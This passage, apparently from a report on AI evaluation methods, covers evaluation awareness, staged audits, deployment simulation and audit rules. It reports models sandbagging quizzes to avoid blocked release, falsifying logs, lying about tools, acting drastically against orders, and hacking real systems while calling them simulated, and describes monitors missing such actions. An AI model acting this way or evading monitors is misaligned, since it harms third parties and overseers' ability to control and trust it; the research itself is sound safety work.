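A third measure is to ask the model directly which of two transcripts is more realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a copy of the target compares an audit transcript with a real one. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A perfect imitation would score 50 percent. GPT-5.5 hardly ever voiced suspicion during audits, but it picked the audit as more realistic only 1 percent of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat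 spontaneous statements as a lower bound on awareness and the side-by-side comparison as closer to an upper bound, since a model that can identify an audit when asked may not be checking for one while being audited.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The usual worry is that a model will look safer than it is if it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was in a test.

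Misbehaviour doesn't always fall as models become more aware of being tested. OpenAI reports that awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved, but in several of its test scenarios, misbehaviour stayed about as common, or became more common, as the model reasoned more about grading and oversight. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score on a quiz will block its release. Between late training and release, the share of runs with reasoning about grading and oversight rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and the share in which the model deliberately underperformed rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

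*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a model might misbehave because it thinks the researchers want to see misbehaviour. In one experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, strengthening internal features linked to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. This connects sycophancy with evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show how much of the misbehaviour in other audits was put on for researchers.

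A fall in both awareness and misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent between late training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned to keep such reasoning out of its written thoughts.

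### Making scenarios more realistic

Auditors can try to remove the clues that reveal a scenario is a test. *Petri 2.0* distinguishes between clues in the task itself and clues in its surroundings. The refund scenario has to give the assistant a chance to hide its own mistake, even if that looks suspicious, but auditors can leave out the supervisor's announcement that nobody will check the figures.

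Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a filter that sends implausible actions back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3 percent. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because the temptations now came later and among more mundane material, so some models missed them. A low score on a realistic scenario can therefore mean that the target never noticed the opportunity to misbehave.

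Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with a method they call *critique refinement*. Before each turn, the auditor drafts several versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table shows the results on about 149 seeds.

| Target | Realism win rate before | After | Concerning behaviour |
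| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the same model guided the revisions and judged the finished transcripts. Even after the revisions, every target model could usually distinguish the audit from real use.

Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the differences in the last column to changes in the scenarios, rather than to awareness making Claude and Gemini hide bad behaviour in obvious tests and GPT-5.5 exaggerate it. The refined scenarios were subtler and longer, so they tested different things. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour had consisted of drastic steps that nobody asked for. For example, it emailed a regulator when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no human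 to turn to. The realistic scenarios never combined those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests but often went along when the harm was hidden in routine work.

Making a scenario more realistic usually changes the temptation as well, so a change in behaviour could come from either. Refining a scenario can also move it away from what the seed was meant to test, which happened most with GPT-5.5.

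With limited computing time, auditors also have to trade realism against thoroughness. When the team used a similar amount of computing time on longer audits, with 235 auditor turns instead of 30, the worst stretch of each audit showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement had found, but it was much less realistic. Longer audits are better for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, while refinement is better if the auditor suspects that the model is changing its behaviour because it recognises the test.

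Another approach is to replace invented surroundings with real ones. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding software, with the instructions and tool definitions it would have in actual use, although the auditor still makes up most of the tool results. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding scenarios, the add-on raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9 to 21 percent, but Opus 4.8's only from 2 to 3 percent. In a separate test on five reward-hacking scenarios, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code, and the average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The bank could likewise stage its refund scenario inside a copy of the live assistant.

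### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models working on hacking exercises broke into real organisations' systems. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated.

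In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that the targets were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and said it shouldn't have inferred so much about the models' beliefs from what they said.

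In the September assessment, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged each tool result from the incident on its own, and took 79 percent of them as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way at only 1 percent of its steps. The model could recognise the evidence, but the context of the exercise, and perhaps commitment to a plan, led the model to explain it away.

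Anthropic then edited the evidence and replayed the incident from the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model said its target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it carried on about 45 percent of the time either way. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan completely. A test that measured only what the model said about its situation would have suggested that the extra evidence made it much safer.

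Permission affected Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour more than whether the target was real. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it kept engaging with the company's systems when Anthropic replayed the incident.

| Evidence added to the replay | Continued |
| --- | --- |
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
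| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These rates show which change in the situation affected the model's behaviour. They don't predict what it would do from the start, because the replays begin partway through a run in which it had already gone beyond what it was permitted to do.

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since staged such a scenario, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's output expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake. That belief was correct here, so the rates are difficult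 to apply to real systems. But an auditor can't dismiss them, because Mythos 5's output expressed the same belief when it misbehaved on real systems.

In a simplified simulation of a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, none of eight production Claude models carried out the attack. A ninth model, which Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack, did so in 38 percent of runs. This positive control showed that the scenario could bring out the attack.

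The incidents also exposed a weakness in grading. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify them as causing no real harm. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half. A judge in a staged audit could make the same mistake, so it is worth grading the actions separately from the model's explanations.

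### What a contrived scenario can show

Critics doubt that elaborate stories reveal much about ordinary behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were too quick to see human traits in animals, and that AI researchers risk doing the same. This criticism applies especially to adaptive audits. If an auditor keeps rewriting a story until the model misbehaves, the final transcript is weak evidence of what the model usually does, or why.

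Defenders reply that these audits are meant to show what a model can do under conditions that may one day arise. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic says that how much a transcript matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly occur in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. It chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test, but acknowledges this is far from sufficient.

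The 2026 incidents support the defenders on the first condition. In four separate runs, a model received an impossible hacking task, found an internet connection that it had been told didn't exist, and discovered a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. A seed describing these events would have looked absurdly contrived beforehand. But the incidents don't show that such behaviour is common. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity, and Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

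Control scenarios can answer part of the criticism. OpenAI ran a second version of its quiz scenario in which a low score, rather than a high one, would block the model's release. Reasoning about the test increased during training only in the original version, which rewarded underperforming, so the increase wasn't just a general reaction to being tested.

Suppose the bank's auditor stages the refund scenario 50 times, and in three runs the assistant leaves its duplicate payment out of the summary. The auditor should also stage a version in which a different employee made the mistake. If the assistant leaves that mistake out just as often, it may simply write poor summaries. If it reports that mistake every time, the auditor has some reason to suspect that it conceals its own errors, though three cases are too few to be sure. Neither result means that the assistant would hide 6 percent of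 its real mistakes, because the auditor chose the circumstances.

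## Observation of deployed systems: replayed traffic and later outcomes

Users choose the circumstances of real conversations, unlike staged ones, but an unreleased model has no users yet. Its developer can instead take conversations people had with the previous model, have the new model write a new final reply to each, and count the failures. After release, the developer can check how well that count predicted failures in real use.

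The fullest test of this idea comes from OpenAI, which published it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
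3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known behaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The bank could do the same when its supplier offers a new version of the assistant. If a customer disputed a payment over three messages last year, the new version would receive the whole exchange and write only the final reply. The replay can't show how the customer would have reacted to a different first answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

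The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It excluded business accounts, coding agents, chats with attached files and users who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, so its forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. It tracked 20 behaviours for each release. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

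The forecasts for GPT-5.4 deserve the most weight because the team finalized them before any member had looked at the outcomes, while those for earlier releases were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts, which came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and with a forecast that nothing would change.

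The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases across the releases, the real rate of a behaviour covered by the difficult prompts changed at least 1.5-fold. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the results were tied each time and couldn't indicate which model was worse. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the difficult prompts in seven, a much smaller lead.

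OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error was 1.5-fold. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because some behaviours are always much more common than others and most rates don't change much between releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

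The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
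| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But it underestimated 21-fold how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, a behaviour called *calculator hacking*.

Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to a score based on the probability each forecast gave to the observed counts. On this score, the simulation beat the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was slightly worse on average. Excluding calculator hacking, the two averages would have been almost equal.

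The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours that changed at least 1.5-fold, predicting 8 of them with a smaller error than "no change". But selecting behaviours that changed puts "no change" at a disadvantage, and an auditor can't make that selection before the release, when they can see only which forecasts differ from the old rates. For GPT-5.4, nine forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and six of those behaviours then moved in the predicted direction.

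The team's conclusions also changed between versions of the analysis. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes, and correcting them helped the rival forecasts. The table gives the p-value for each comparison, and a low value favours the simulation.

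| Version | Against "no change" | Against the difficult prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts from April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, with the mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not clearly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues say even the 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The method looks promising for spotting large changes, but so far an auditor has little reason to prefer its exact rates to last year's.

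### Errors from the simulation and errors from the inputs

A forecast can go wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce real conditions, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release.

- Comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's real rates isolates errors from the simulated environment, since the messages are the same.
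- Comparing it with the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the change in messages, since the model and the environment are the same.

Flaws in the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replayed replies were generated with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this mismatch.

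This is encouraging for anyone who builds a corpus from past traffic, because the change in traffic did fairly little damage to the forecasts. But the test was mild, since the releases were months apart and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a major new feature. The rates also varied from week to week within a release, often by more than they changed between releases, so recent conversations are probably a better source than old ones. Updates to the models' instructions during those weeks may explain some of this variation.

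The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools. Suppose the bank replays a complaint from last March about an overdraft charge. If the account-lookup tool returns today's balance, the assistant may correctly say the account isn't overdrawn, and the grader will count a failure that no customer would have seen. Letting an untested assistant use live systems would be worse, because it might issue a real refund.

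OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model simulate the tool results. In a trial on 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, another model tried to tell the simulated runs from the real ones. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The error rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

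Comparing two simulations can also cancel some of the errors they share. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the developer's safety report on the model, compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, not with the old model's real rate. The bank should likewise run its current assistant on the same conversations as the new version.

According to the same document, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but then changed the simulation so much that it could no longer compare them fairly with the real rates. In a separate check, the replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, as a coding agent, would more often take actions to which users would strongly object, and monitoring of employees' real use showed increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of Sol, so this wasn't purely a forecast from the old model's traffic.

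### Whether models recognise a replay

Replayed conversations come from real users, so they contain few of the clues that reveal a staged test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 5.1 percent of the replays and 5.4 percent of the real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9 to 100 percent for several standard tests. The standard tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

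The replay matched the original traffic less closely in a later study of coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra is more prone to such reasoning than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same replayed tasks was 2.8 percent. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has since seen more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, though the finding isn't specific to replays.

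This matters because the replay made Astra look much safer than its predecessor, Sol, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour compared with 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that Astra did better only because it suspected a test, but it may have had suspicions that didn't appear in its reasoning.

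### Failures that replays miss

A replay can find only failures that its conversations provoke. OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At the bank, a failure at that rate would still happen about five times in a million messages. A replay of 200,000 messages with no failures wouldn't rule out that rate, since the upper bound would be about 1 in 67,000. The methods described earlier for estimating rare failures might make it possible to measure rarer behaviours, and Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the bias.

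There is also little evidence about how well the automated audit finds new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. This is a useful positive control because the old conversations contained no examples for the model to copy, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues infer that no new kind of misalignment was more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times.

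The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a model's behaviour can differ between ordinary and extreme cases. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, 0.135 percent of its runs received a serious flag. OpenAI also gave it some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting shortcut that involved breaking into a system outside the task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system 55.4 percent of the time. The first figure estimates roughly how often employees would encounter serious misbehaviour in their normal work. It can't be used to predict the second, because ordinary work rarely includes such problems.

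### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors usually can't see users' private conversations with a developer's models, but they can replay public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published.

Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models and compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with the models' real rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An outsider can therefore use this method to estimate roughly how often a common problem occurs,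 but would often be wrong about which model has the higher rate.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. The errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving agents and tools, such as promising to work in the background, than for the others. WildChat has little material that could provoke these six behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

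Outsiders also rarely see a model's private reasoning, which graders use to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error changed only a little for most of these behaviours, but it grew about threefold for concealed uncertainty.

One advantage of public conversations is that anyone can use them to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the staged-audit tool described earlier, the two rankings were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how models behave under pressure. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may instead depend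 mostly on everyday faults, such as complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about severe faults. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, though using a different OpenAI judge hardly changed the order.

The error figures come from OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI could calculate them because the calculation required its private data. An auditor who uses WildChat to test another company's model doesn't know how large the error is. A company that won't share its conversations could still run the auditor's procedure on them and report the rates.

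### A hospital model checked against patients

OpenAI graded the conversations before and after release with the same procedure, so a good match shows that the replay predicted the grader's verdicts. Any kind of failure that the grader misses would be missing from both rates. Medical records allow a more independent check, because doctors eventually find out which patients were ill.

Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, but outsiders had published little about how well it worked. In its own documents, Epic reported an *area under the curve* of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5.

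*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert for 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, the group it could have helped most.

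Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as it advises customers to do. The study also covered only one hospital system and used its own definition of sepsis, which may explain part of the gap. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's patient data before use.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found that a test can also overstate such a model's performance by counting predictions made too late. When the study counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the area under the curve was 0.62. When it also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as guessing. The model had apparently been relying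 on the tests and treatments that doctors ordered because of their suspicions. A corpus of complete records can hide this problem even if every record is real and every diagnosis is correct. The bank's corpus would have the same flaw if it included notes that staff added after resolving a complaint, because the live assistant won't have those notes.

### Driverless cars: mileage and staged crashes

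Developers of driverless cars can also observe outcomes directly, but the most important ones are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, so the fleet needs

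*n* = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Checking more common outcomes takes much less driving. By the same calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of just bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing about 96 deaths.

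Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Even with no deaths, that record would be consistent with a rate as high as 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, over twice the human rate. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human rate includes every death, regardless of fault. If the developer counts this one, the distance needed to show a death rate no higher than the human one rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

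The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have in the same areas. The researchers work for Waymo. Serious crashes are still few, so the exact percentage is uncertain, and the reduction in deaths may not be as large.

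Because mileage accumulates slowly, developers also stage dangerous situations on test tracks and in simulation. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's software in control of one of the vehicles in each simulation. Like replaying a conversation, this tests a new system in a situation that really occurred.

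| Whose place the software took | Simulations | Avoided the crash | Made it less severe | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver who started the crash | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The other driver | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle struck the simulated Waymo from behind. These results suggest that the software handles many situations in which people die, and ordinary driving in Chandler would not have tested it on so many of them. The results don't give a crash rate, because the researchers selected crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid.

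Crashes by human drivers also include few of the mistakes that only a driverless car would make. In October 2023, another car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Most human drivers would have stayed stopped, so a developer who tested only on reconstructed human crashes would probably never have included that situation.

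## Audit practice: what laws, standards and auditors ask of a test set

Laws and standards on AI mostly require developers to test their systems and keep records of the results, but they are much vaguer about the test cases. The table covers the EU AI Act, the code of practice that supplements it, New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, and NIST's guidance on benchmarks. None sets a minimum number of cases or a maximum failure rate.

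| Rule | Status | Representative data | Adversarial testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 (high-risk systems) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Implied |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most advanced general-purpose models) | Applies since August 2025 | Not mentioned | Required |
| EU code of practice (the same models) | Voluntary | Results must be a usable guide to behaviour outside the test | Tests must match the abilities of likely misusers |
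| Local Law 144 | In force | Records of real use, where there are enough | Not required |
| NIST's benchmark guidance | Voluntary | Benchmarks should fit the purpose of the test | Not its subject |

### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU AI Act's main requirements for test data apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for recruitment and for judging whether people can repay a loan. The bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only answers questions about cards and payments, but it would be if the bank used it to assess borrowers.

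These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for recruitment and credit tools, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for these tools and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The opening recitals of the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite delays in preparing technical standards on how to comply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. A system that goes on sale before its date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

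The amended wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires test sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that "representative" can mean either a miniature of the population or a sample that covers its variety. Article 10 doesn't specify which meaning applies, but it lets a developer combine several data sets to meet the standard. The bank could therefore use one corpus that mirrors real use and a second with extra conversations about customers who have died.

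The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. This stops a developer from choosing a threshold that the system has already met, but the developer still picks the number. A bank that chose a failure rate of 1 percent would need 299 test cases without a failure to support it at 95 percent confidence, while one that chose 0.1 percent would need 2,995. A regulator could object that 1 percent is too lax for the purpose, but couldn't point to a figure in the law.

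Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and resilience against attempts to exploit the system's weaknesses. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address "where appropriate". Article 15 doesn't require adversarial testing, but Article 9 says that testing must ensure compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems, and it is hard to see how a developer could show resilience to attacks without trying some. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the robustness provisions of Articles 15 and 55. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can cost developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

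### The most advanced models in Europe

The July 2026 amendment didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models. Article 55, reproduced on the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, applies to models that pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

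Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The independent experts who drafted its safety chapter expected only about 5 to 15 companies to need it, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed of these documents about what makes a test good. Its glossary divides the quality of an evaluation into three parts. *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test setting. Developers may show it with, for example, "large enough sample sizes", measures of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions and precautions against training on the test data. *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results from the same materials. *External validity* means that the evaluation is "suitably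 calibrated" for its results to stand in for behaviour outside the test. Developers may show this by documenting the test environment, its variety and the ways it differs from real use.

These are all sensible, but they are examples, and none comes with a number. Documenting a difference from real use also doesn't show how much it matters. A developer could truthfully record that 2 percent of real traffic has no counterpart in the test, and the system might still fail on all of that traffic. The code leaves each company to define its own acceptable level of risk.

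The code also covers *elicitation*, which means bringing out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the requirement: elicitation must be state-of-the-art, must minimise deception by the model, and must match both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use. This requirement partly answers the question left open by an attack success rate reported alone, since a test with one attempt per request wouldn't match a well-funded attacker. The quicker, "lighter-touch" evaluations that companies also run during development don't have to meet this standard.

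Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the model too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the company can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts, and when the model is already known to be about as safe as an accepted one.

The second exception relies partly on test scores. The new model must score no higher than the accepted model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. High scores count against it because these benchmarks measure potentially dangerous capabilities. Small benchmarks are a weak basis for this comparison. Suppose the accepted model has a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly and the new model has a 35 percent chance. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the more capable model would score no higher about a quarter of the time, if the two models'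 results are independent. The code requires companies to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for such errors but again doesn't specify how wide. Companies must also know of no other reason to expect more risk.

### Hiring tools in New York, and NIST's guidance

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group.

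If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law doesn't say whether that is acceptable, and chance could easily produce a gap of six people. If the tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. A reader of the published summary therefore needs the number of applicants as well as the ratio.

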